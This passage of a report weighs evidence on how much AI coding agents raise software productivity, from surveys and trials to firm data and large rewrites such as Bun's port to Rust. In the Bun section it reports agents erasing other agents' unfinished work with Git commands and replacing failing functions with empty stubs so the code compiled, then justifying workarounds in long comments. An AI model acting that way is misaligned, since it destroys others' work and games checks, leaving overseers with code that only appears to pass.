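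METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found the expected difference between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. They may have adjusted their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also do different kinds of work.

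Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, surveys developers about the hours AI saves them. The share claiming to save at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% said their work had less friction than before they had AI. *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* (Harris, 2026) also describes growing frustration with the tools.

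The real savings probably didn't fall that sharply in a year when agents improved so much. Some developers may now be comparing AI with last year's tools instead of with working unaided, or may have started to count the time they spend correcting its output. The sample may also include more reluctant users. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI has become less useful, but it is a good reason to distrust the 68% figure.

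Activity logs alone are not enough to tell whether AI makes developers faster. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that 82.3% of surveyed developers believed AI had made them more productive, and its logs showed that AI users typed more over time. Developers who didn't use AI also typed more over time, though the increase was slower.

### A trial that a team can run

A team can get more reliable evidence from a small trial on its own work than from a survey. It should decide what to measure before the trial starts, because if it checks many measures afterwards, it will probably find one that improved by chance. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in earlier research, with a typical study using about five. For most teams, the best main measure is the total time people spend finishing a task to the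 usual standard.

The shopping app's team could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose two ways of working that everyone will accept.** These could be the current agent and a newer one, or interactive and autonomous use. A comparison with no AI at all is still possible, but the team should keep it short and get everyone's agreement beforehand.
2. **Take all suitable tasks from the team's normal list.** Developers shouldn't pick which ones to include. If somebody has to leave a task out, they should record the reason before the assignment.
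3. **Estimate each task.** The developer who will do it writes down how long it would take using the current method.
4. **Assign the method at random.** A program does this separately for each developer's tasks, so that everyone uses both methods.
5. **Record people's time.** This includes writing requests, answering the agent's questions, checking and correcting its work, and other people's code review. It excludes time when the agent is running and the developer is doing something else. The team should record the total waiting time separately.
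6. **Follow every task to the end.** Reviewers apply the same standard to both groups, ideally without knowing which method the developer used. The team reports how many tasks in each group were abandoned, and adds any time spent on repairs over the next month.

In the analysis, each task stays in the group the program assigned it to, even if the developer ignored the instruction. Moving it would bring back the original problem, because developers are most likely to ignore the instruction when they expect the other method to work better.

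The team can then use the same kind of calculation as Becker and colleagues, which most spreadsheet programs can do:

```
log(actual time) = a + b × new method + c × log(estimated time)
```

"New method" is 1 for tasks done with the new method and 0 for the others. The program finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the data, and e^*b* − 1 is the proportional change in time. If *b* is −0.22, for example, the new method takes about 20% less time. With logarithms, a 20% saving counts the same on a one-hour task as on a ten-hour one. The developers' estimates make the result more precise because they account for some of the difference in difficulty between tasks. They can't bias the result because developers made them before the tasks were assigned to a method.

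The most common mistake would be to stop the experiment too early. The confidence interval in METR's first trial implies that a task could easily take nearly twice the expected time, or little more than half of it, even after allowing for the estimates. A team whose tasks vary as much would need roughly the following numbers of tasks, split equally between the two methods, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

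| Real saving in time | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 30% | 95 |
| 20% | 240 |
| 10% | 1,100 |

A team of ten that finishes 50 suitable tasks a week could detect a 20% time saving in about five weeks, but would need more than five months to detect a 10% saving. A team of three should probably look only for large differences. If the interval around its estimate runs from 30% less time to 25% more, the team hasn't shown that the two methods are equally fast, and may do better to choose between them on price or quality.

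## From more code to more software: evidence from teams and firms

Experiments on individual developers stop when the developer finishes the task, but customers don't get the change until it has been reviewed and released. Suppose the discount fix waits two days for a developer, takes one day to write, then waits three days for a reviewer and four more for the next release. It reaches customers ten working days after the first complaint. An agent that cuts the day of work to an hour gets the fix to them only about 9% sooner. The developer can start another task in the time saved, so the team may still produce more, but only if reviewers and testers can keep up.

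### Following developers from code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much each generation of tools raised output at each stage of software production. They combined public GitHub activity from more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's private data on who used Copilot. The autocomplete users in the sample started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The activity data run to March 2026.

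The researchers couldn't assign tools at random, so they used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool, and compared how their output changed around the adoption date. They took the non-adopter's figures from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a trace. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22 while the non-adopter goes from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 120% minus 10%, or 110%.

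The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | About 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
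| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

The headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are the sums in the last column. They combine estimates for different people in different years, so no single group of developers went through all three increases. A "project" is a repository that the developer changed in a given week, so the 50% figure means that developers worked in more repositories, not that they created 50% more. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents because the researchers couldn't separate an agent's contribution to a release from its user's. Leaving these agents out of the commit figure too gives about 145% more commits, compared with 30% more releases, which is still a very large gap.

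Each developer's percentage increase counts equally in these averages. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another goes from 50 to 55, their average increase is 105%, but together they make only 14% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of the sample and by 62% in the most active quarter, so total commits rose by a much smaller percentage than the average.

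People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look useful. To see how large this bias might be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Developers who started using Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any computer, made 23% more commits, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which a busy spell at the time of adoption wouldn't explain. Agents almost certainly led to far more coding activity, even if 109% is somewhat too high.

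The evidence on releases is weaker. It covers only developers who had worked on a project with a recent release, which excludes most of the sample. The measure is the number of a developer's recent projects that put out at least one release in a given week, so a project that went from one release a week to three would not change it. This number rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but there was no detectable rise among those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent.

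### A model of why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model of the production line. Suppose the input to one stage, such as the commits that go into a pull request, grows by a factor of *A* while people's effort at that stage stays the same. The stage's output then grows by this factor:

```
growth = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)     where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ
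```

The first parameter, *θ*, measures how heavily a stage depends on its input. A 1% increase in the input initially raises the output by *θ*%. The second, *σ*, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more input can make up for a lack of effort. If *σ* is close to zero, extra input adds almost nothing without more effort. If *σ* is 1, extra input always helps, though by less and less. If *σ* is above 1, plentiful code could largely replace the effort of checking it.

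With *σ* = 0.25, the researchers' estimate, and *θ* = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, *ρ* is −3. The 180% increase in commits corresponds to *A* = 2.8. Raising 2.8 to the power −3 gives about 0.046. Half of that is 0.023, adding 0.5 gives 0.523, and raising 0.523 to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so the next stage gains 24%. If the input became unlimited, the first term would fall to zero and the gain would be 26%, because 0.5 to the power −1/3 is 1.26. When *σ* is 1, the formula reduces to *A* to the power *θ*, which gives a gain of 67% here and has no upper limit as *A* grows.

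The researchers' own estimate of *θ* is about 0.75, which lets more of the gain through.

| *θ* | *σ* | Gain from 2.8 times the input | Gain from unlimited input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% | No limit |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 52% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 116% | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimated both parameters from autocomplete because it speeds up only the writing of code, so every later gain must pass through the remaining stages. Applying the formula once per stage, starting from the 228% increase in lines of code, gives results close to those measured.

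| Stage | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster. If interactive agents only wrote code, the model would predict a gain of about 9% for them too. The measured gain was 20%, most likely because agents also help assemble commits and pull requests. A modest improvement late in the process can therefore increase releases more than a huge improvement at the start.

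The ceilings are probably too low, because the model assumes that people put the same effort into each later stage as before. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The model's fit is also weak evidence for it, because it is easy to fit five figures by choosing two parameters. The GitHub data show where the gains shrink, but the explanation is partly an inference because the data don't include how long anybody spent on review.

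### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted the new apps in four online stores. Because a new app may attract no users, they measured, for three of the stores, how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They used the number of ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two.

| Store | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|
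| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025 after a long decline, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store (browser add-ons) | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as before agents |

The fourth store, SourceForge, is an older site for desktop programs and had no clear increase in new programs. The timing of the rise in the other stores fits the spread of agents, though Chrome's rise started in 2024, before most agents were available.

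A larger share of new apps also attracted few users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit, even by giving them a better choice of niche products.

That conclusion goes a little too far. On Apple's figures, the share of apps that found an audience fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third. An app that a café owner makes for six employees would also count as a failure here, even if they found it very useful. But the flat totals are good evidence that the new apps had not produced many big successes by early 2026. The researchers can't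 tell whether this is because the extra apps are worse or because people's attention is limited. They also had no data on the software that firms write for their own use.

### More code and slower reviews inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines what happens between writing code and finishing a product. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. These records link code on GitHub to entries, called issues, in Jira, which firms use to plan their work. A Jira issue normally counts as resolved only when its code is running in the live product, so resolved issues are a better measure of finished work than pull requests.

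The August version of the paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares firms that adopted agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, and that these delays had little to do with how quickly a firm's output was already growing. This is plausible, but the design is less convincing than random assignment because a new head of engineering might buy agents and reorganise teams in the same month.

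The paper's 14 November revision uses data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) gives the new figures. Several of the August figures on review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
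|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No clear change, a rise above 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The increases in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its developers never use the agent. But the pattern is similar. In the August version, firms wrote considerably more code but finished about as much work as before. To check whether issues had become bigger, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average prediction did not change.

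The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the largest increase compatible with the August data. The difference may be because agents became more useful during 2026 and firms learned to use them better, but the sample of firms also changed. The new estimate is borderline, so it is also compatible with a very small gain. Taken at face value, it means about 38% of the increase in pull requests reached the finished product.

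After adoption, reviewers asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from about 13%. According to Woodruff, reviewers took 60% longer to start a review and 59% longer to complete it. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms accordingly put 23% less labour into coding and 43% more into review. There was no clear change in the number of bug reports per developer.

These firms' reviewers seem to have responded to agents by reading more carefully. The open-source developers whom Awan followed did the opposite, but their reviews also became quicker in projects without visible AI. Firms that pay for detailed statistics on their engineers may also be more disciplined than most. The study has no data on outages, so a steady number of bug reports doesn't rule out a few serious failures.

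### Why other company figures look better

LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, which compared 24 organisations that used the code editor Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. Firms merged 39% more pull requests once Cursor's agent became their default way of working. The share of changes that developers soon reversed did not rise significantly.

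This is encouraging because a merged pull request has at least passed the firm's review. It also partly agrees with Chen and Stratton's results, which showed a large rise in pull requests too. The two studies differ mainly in the last stage of work they measure. As in the autocomplete trials, splitting a job into more pull requests would raise the count without finishing any more issues. Teams may also merge more tests, documentation and tidying-up, which LeadDev lists among the jobs people gave to Cursor's agent. That work may be valuable even if customers don't notice it. With only 32 organisations in the comparison, the 39% estimate could also be quite inaccurate.

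Raw comparisons between firms can exaggerate the effect of AI much more. Jellyfish advertises that the quarter of its customers that use AI most handle twice as many pull requests as those with low use. Chen and Stratton used the same company's data and found increases of 23% to 36%. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of firm that adopts AI heavily. A young company with a small, simple product may have merged twice as many pull requests as a bank before either bought an agent. Chen and Stratton compared changes within firms over time, which removes lasting differences like this one.

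### Effects on employment

In the August version, Chen and Stratton detected no effect of agents on how many people firms employed. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm with 100 engineers could have lost ten because of AI without the study detecting it.

Slower hiring would also take time to appear in these figures. Suppose a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and it normally replaces them all. If it hires a quarter fewer people because of AI, its workforce shrinks by only 2.5% in the first year, a decline too small for Chen and Stratton to rule out. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic chose these companies from its own customers, so the interviews can't show how common reduced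 hiring is.

Surveys of the wider economy have so far found that AI has had little effect on employment or productivity. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports US Census Bureau data from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not affected their number of employees in the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

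These surveys are weak evidence about programmers' jobs, because most of the businesses in them write little software. In the Census Bureau's survey, at least 92% of firms reported no change in every sector except information, which includes software publishers. The executives in the other survey used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and many would not know how much time their engineers were saving.

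### Is review really the bottleneck?

We would expect these longer waits if reviewers had too much to read. When a team is already busy, a small increase in work can cause a large increase in waiting. Suppose the shopping app's reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week and receive 35. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random, the average time from submission to finished review is 1 divided by the spare capacity. With spare capacity of 15 pull requests a week, that is 1/15 of a week, or a third of a working day. If agents raise the number of pull requests by 29%, to 45, the spare capacity falls to 5 and the average time triples to a full working day.

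Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the part of the code under review did 83% of the reviews. One engineer told the researchers that only one senior colleague, who looked at the engineer's work about once a week, could approve changes to the project. Nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but according to Pipeline Mag the tools commented on only about 11% of pull requests.

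But the volume of work can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers requested changes to twice as large a share of pull requests, even though the average pull request didn't get bigger. Agents' drafts may need more correction than people's did, which fits the findings that maintainers reject many changes that pass their tests and that agent-written lines later need more bug fixes. More reviewers will solve a problem of volume, but better agents and clearer requests will do more if the problem is the quality of the drafts. In Chen and Stratton's model, both volume and quality play a part.

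Stricter rules could also produce longer waits and more requests for changes, even if the code were as good as before. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring senior staff to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. This is one account from 21 interviews, so it is unclear how many firms did the same. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10% in 2022, before companies had reason to write rules about agents, so such rules can't explain that gap. Strict rules probably contribute to the delays at some firms without being the main reason that gains shrink.

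Another possibility is that the gains take time to appear. Firms have often taken years to reorganise around a new technology. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Many of the people Anthropic interviewed found that the most valuable uses of AI involved changing roles and workplaces around it. Chen and Stratton's estimate for finished work rose between August and November, and releases in the GitHub data increased gradually after adoption. Both findings fit this explanation, but better models would produce the same pattern, and neither study can separate the two explanations. Researchers could test this by following firms that adopted agents on the same date and comparing those that changed how they review and release code with those that didn't.

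Finally, the measures could be missing real improvements. If the team used to fix only the discount but now also adds ten tests and corrects the receipt page, Jira still records one resolved issue. Chen and Stratton's check on the size of issues is based on how long an engineer would be expected to need, so it wouldn't detect better work on the same issue. Fewer bug reports would have been good evidence of better work, but the study found no clear drop.

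Counting lines of code makes the gap look larger than it is. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, so some of the 741% increase in lines wasn't a gain in useful work. Code length shouldn't much affect the number of commits or releases, though, and the gap between those two is also large. Demirer and colleagues also found that commits didn't get smaller after adoption, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more commits.

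The evidence for a review bottleneck is fairly strong for the firms in Jellyfish's data, where the longer waits, extra comments and shift of labour all fit it. It is much less certain that review limits the developers on GitHub, many of whom work alone and may have nobody to wait for. Their limit could just as easily be deciding what to build, testing it or finding users.

### What better agents could change

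Most of these results describe agents that developers have since replaced. The GitHub data include only people who adopted a tool by December 2025, and Sarkar's results came out in November 2025. Even the newest figures, in Chen and Stratton's revision, end in August 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are a good guide to what happened when firms added earlier agents to the way they already worked, but not to the most that agents can achieve.

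If review is the limit, it matters a great deal which stage the next improvement affects. The model's formula can be extended by letting the effort at the next stage become more productive as well. With *θ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.25, as in the first example, the results are:

| Change | Gain at the next stage |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times the code, same reviewing | 24% |
| 5.6 times the code, same reviewing | 26% |
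| 2.8 times the code, reviewing 50% more productive | 80% |

Doubling the amount of code again would add almost nothing, but a moderate improvement in reviewing would more than triple the gain. An agent could help without reviewing any code itself. It would save reviewers time if its drafts needed half as many corrections or came with tests that had failed on the old code.

Chen and Stratton reach a similar conclusion with their own model. In the November version, according to Woodruff, they simulate the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, firms' software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly agents will improve and shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the difference between them gives firms a strong reason to speed up review.

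MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang expect better AI to ease these limits. Agents have already done so to some extent, since they raised pull requests and releases by more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. It is less clear that agents will help with stages that depend on other people, such as agreeing on what the discount rule should be or persuading customers to try the app.

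Woodruff warns that a firm can also speed up review by doing less of it, for example by letting one model approve another model's work or by setting a target for how quickly reviewers must respond. The average time to approval would fall, as it would after a real improvement. A team can check for this by recording when each issue is started, submitted, first reviewed, approved and released, along with any bug fixes it needs in the following months. The dates show which stage is delaying the work. If approvals get faster and later fixes do not increase, the improvement is probably real, but if fixes do increase, reviewers may be reading less.

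## Company reports: large rewrites and AI laboratories' own development

Individual projects can have much larger gains than the averages across hundreds of firms. In 2026 several companies reported that one engineer using many agents had done in days or months what would have taken a team a year or more. The best-known projects were rewrites, in which developers translate a working program into another programming language and try to keep its behaviour the same.

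Most companies used to avoid rewriting their software because it took years and gave customers nothing new in the meantime. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a famous essay from 2000 in which the programmer Joel Spolsky blamed the decline of the browser company Netscape on its decision to rewrite its code from scratch.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the Zig programming language. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

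Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the rewrite was meant to get rid of memory faults. A program that never releases memory it has finished with uses more and more of it, and one that releases memory too early or twice may crash. In Zig, programmers write most of these releases by hand, and Bun's developers kept missing cases. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that remain.

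Sumner decided to translate all 535,496 lines at once and to keep the structure of the old code, so that the team would still recognise it. Preparation began with about three hours of discussion with Claude on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which Claude turned into a written guide. Agents then worked out when the program should release each kind of data. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

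For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code released a block of memory that another part of the program was still closing, and that part would then have released it again.

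Up to 64 agents worked at once, spread over four copies of the repository. At nearly every stage, an automatic check produced the next list of tasks.

| Stage | Source of the next task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the files | The list of Zig files | Agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet |
| Make the code compile | Errors from the Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors, which agents fixed one part of the program at a time |
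| Make the program start | Crashes when running Bun's commands | Agents fixed the crashes command by command |
| Pass the tests on one machine | Failing tests, from about 100 files at a time | Some tests used so much disk space and memory that the machine crashed |
| Pass the tests on six types of computer | Failing tests on each type | 972 failing test files fell to 23 in two days, and later to none |

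The existing test suite could test the new version because it was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, instead of Zig. On Linux it contains 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed by hand that they were running.

The agents needed a lot of correction. Within two minutes of the first full run, some of them had used Git commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the task was to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within hours. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read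 the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, but seldom repaired the code directly.

The team merged the port on 14 May, 11 days after starting. The work used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output, which would cost a customer about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

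Nobody could read a change of more than a million lines in that time. Sumner read a lot of the Rust code alongside the original Zig. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guide.

### What people found after the merge

By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's code contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if something supposedly impossible happens. This line also added a file to the list of those that update live while a developer edits them. Rust keeps assertions of this kind in the version that developers use for debugging but removes them from the version that users receive, so the file wasn't added in the users' version.

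Another fault came from a temporary value that was never replaced. An agent had written 64 where the old code used 2,048, with a comment that a later stage would supply the proper figure. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

The new version also fixed old bugs. In Sumner's test, the Zig version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, while the Rust version levelled off at 0.6 gigabytes. The Rust version was also 2% to 5% faster in most benchmarks. About 4% of its code was still in sections where some of the compiler's memory checks are switched off, partly because Bun relies on libraries written in other languages.

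Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner reports few complaints. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet come out.

The public release took much longer than the port. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Shortly before the release, Piirainen, a long-standing user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that this was the longest wait for a stable version since 2022 and that more than 5,000 pull requests were open.

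The delay doesn't prove that the port was bad, because the release also contained many new features. Bun (2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues in its announcement, but they can't all be credited to Rust, because they cover everything since version 1.3.0, which was still in Zig. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes a further release in October that fixed another 166 issues. Users report problems in any popular program, and it is unclear how many of these came from the port.

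### GitHub's Copilot software and Anthropic's C compiler

GitHub used agents to rebuild the Copilot runtime, the harness behind several of its products, in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The original was in TypeScript and needed a large supporting program to run, which made it awkward to build into other software. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is the lead engineer's account of the project.

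GitHub replaced the old program one component at a time while the rest of the team kept adding features. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and Engineer's Codex counts 135 releases during that time. Throughout the work, existing tests of the whole system ran on the mixture of old and new code (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). Toub had 15 agents working on separate branches for the component that coordinates agent sessions.

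The AI charges came to about $120,000, and the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In its publicity, GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. The three-week figure does not include their time. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If nearly all of the code arrived through the 128 pull requests, they averaged about 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can check closely.

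Anthropic's compiler for the C programming language was a new program, although other C compilers already existed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

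The agents made good progress while there were many separate tests to pass, since each could work on a different one. Compiling Linux was harder because it was effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same fault, and they overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having the test program compile most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different faults.

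The finished compiler still needed GCC for one part of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke things that already worked. Anthropic has since replaced the model used in the experiment several times, so a new attempt would probably go better.

### Why these jobs suit agents

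In all three projects, a computer could check whether the program behaved correctly, usually with tests or a reference program that existed before the agents started. Dozens of agents could therefore work for days without waiting for a person to judge each result, and the work could be split into thousands of small tasks. Engineer's Codex describes the old program as an imperfect specification for the new one, because agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun's 19 faults, for example, got past more than a million checks. A team without such tests would have to write them before it could expect similar results.

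AI laboratories also choose jobs of this kind to show what their agents can do. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, December 2025) describes an OpenAI engineer who was using Codex to translate a tool called Bazel Diff into Rust, with the goal of complete compatibility with the original.

### What AI laboratories report about their own development

AI laboratories use agents heavily in their own work, and Bun has become an example. Sumner wrote in August that most of its pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude" rather than from people prompting Claude. By Piirainen's count, one automated account made 15,800 commits to Bun in a month, while Sumner made 790. Commit counts like these measure how active the agents are, but they are weak evidence of how much the software improved.

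Staff surveys are closer to a measure of productivity. A LessWrong forum user, wunan, quoted figures from an Anthropic system card, the report the company publishes with a new model. Among heavy AI users at the company, the median estimate was that AI doubled their productivity, and the average was more than threefold. Forum members doubted these estimates, partly because developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A few people claiming tenfold gains can also raise the average well above the typical employee's estimate.

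In a review published in November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by about a factor of two. This is a much bigger claim than the survey's, although the number is the same. Suppose an advance takes ten months, with six months of people's work and four months of waiting for computers to run experiments. If AI doubles the speed of people's work, the advance takes seven months, which is about 1.4 times as fast. To halve the total to five months, people would have to do their six months of work in one, unless AI also made the experiments faster or helped researchers choose better ones.

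Outsiders have difficulty checking an estimate like this and depend heavily on what the company shares. In an earlier review from May, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates research and development. METR says Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that isn't public, including the company's own tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

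METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this private evidence, so readers can see where they have to trust METR, but they can't repeat the analysis. This is still better than relying on the company alone, because METR can ask awkward questions and has published results the industry didn't welcome, such as the slowdown in its first trial.

### How much weight to give a success story

Companies choose which projects to write about. Sumner began the port as a week-long test and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, there would probably have been no article, and nobody knows how many similar attempts other teams have abandoned. Sumner is open about false starts, but they were all part of a project that succeeded, so they don't show how often such projects fail.

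A report that counts every attempt is more useful for estimating the chance that the next task will succeed than a figure such as a million lines in 11 days. Microsoft counted every attempt in the main repository of .NET, its platform for building software. Over ten months, Copilot's agent opened 878 pull requests there, and the team merged 535, or 61%.

The size of the gain also depends on Sumner's guess about how long people would have needed. Three engineers working for a year would put in about 690 working days, roughly 60 times the 11 days that Sumner spent on the port. But other people worked on Bun between the merge and the release, and Sumner doesn't report how much of their time went on the port. If it was 160 days, the ratio would fall to about 4. A port by hand would have needed some of the same follow-up work, which would raise the ratio again. If Sumner's guess was also several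 times too high, most of the saving could disappear.

Sumner adds that nobody would have done the port by hand, because it would have stopped other improvements for a year. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory faults one at a time. The agents therefore made a new kind of project practical, and its value depends on how much better Bun is now, which an estimate of the hours saved can't measure.

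Most company reports appear too soon to show how much work the code takes to maintain. The evidence for Bun is better than for the other projects. Its code and bug reports are public, its developers listed the faults they had introduced, and a very widely used product has run on it for months. This is good evidence that the port works, but it doesn't yet show whether the new code will be easier to maintain over several years. The thousands of open pull requests may also become a burden.

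Anthropic and GitHub sell coding agents, so both benefit when people believe these accounts. Readers can check part of the Bun account against the public record. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's reconstruction of the port, found 276 merges in the commit history. Together with the 6,502 other commits Sumner counted, they match his total of 6,778. Anyone can also run the tests. But the commit history doesn't record how many hours people worked, so readers have to rely on Sumner for that figure, which matters most in calculating the gain.

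## Working out whether an agent pays for itself

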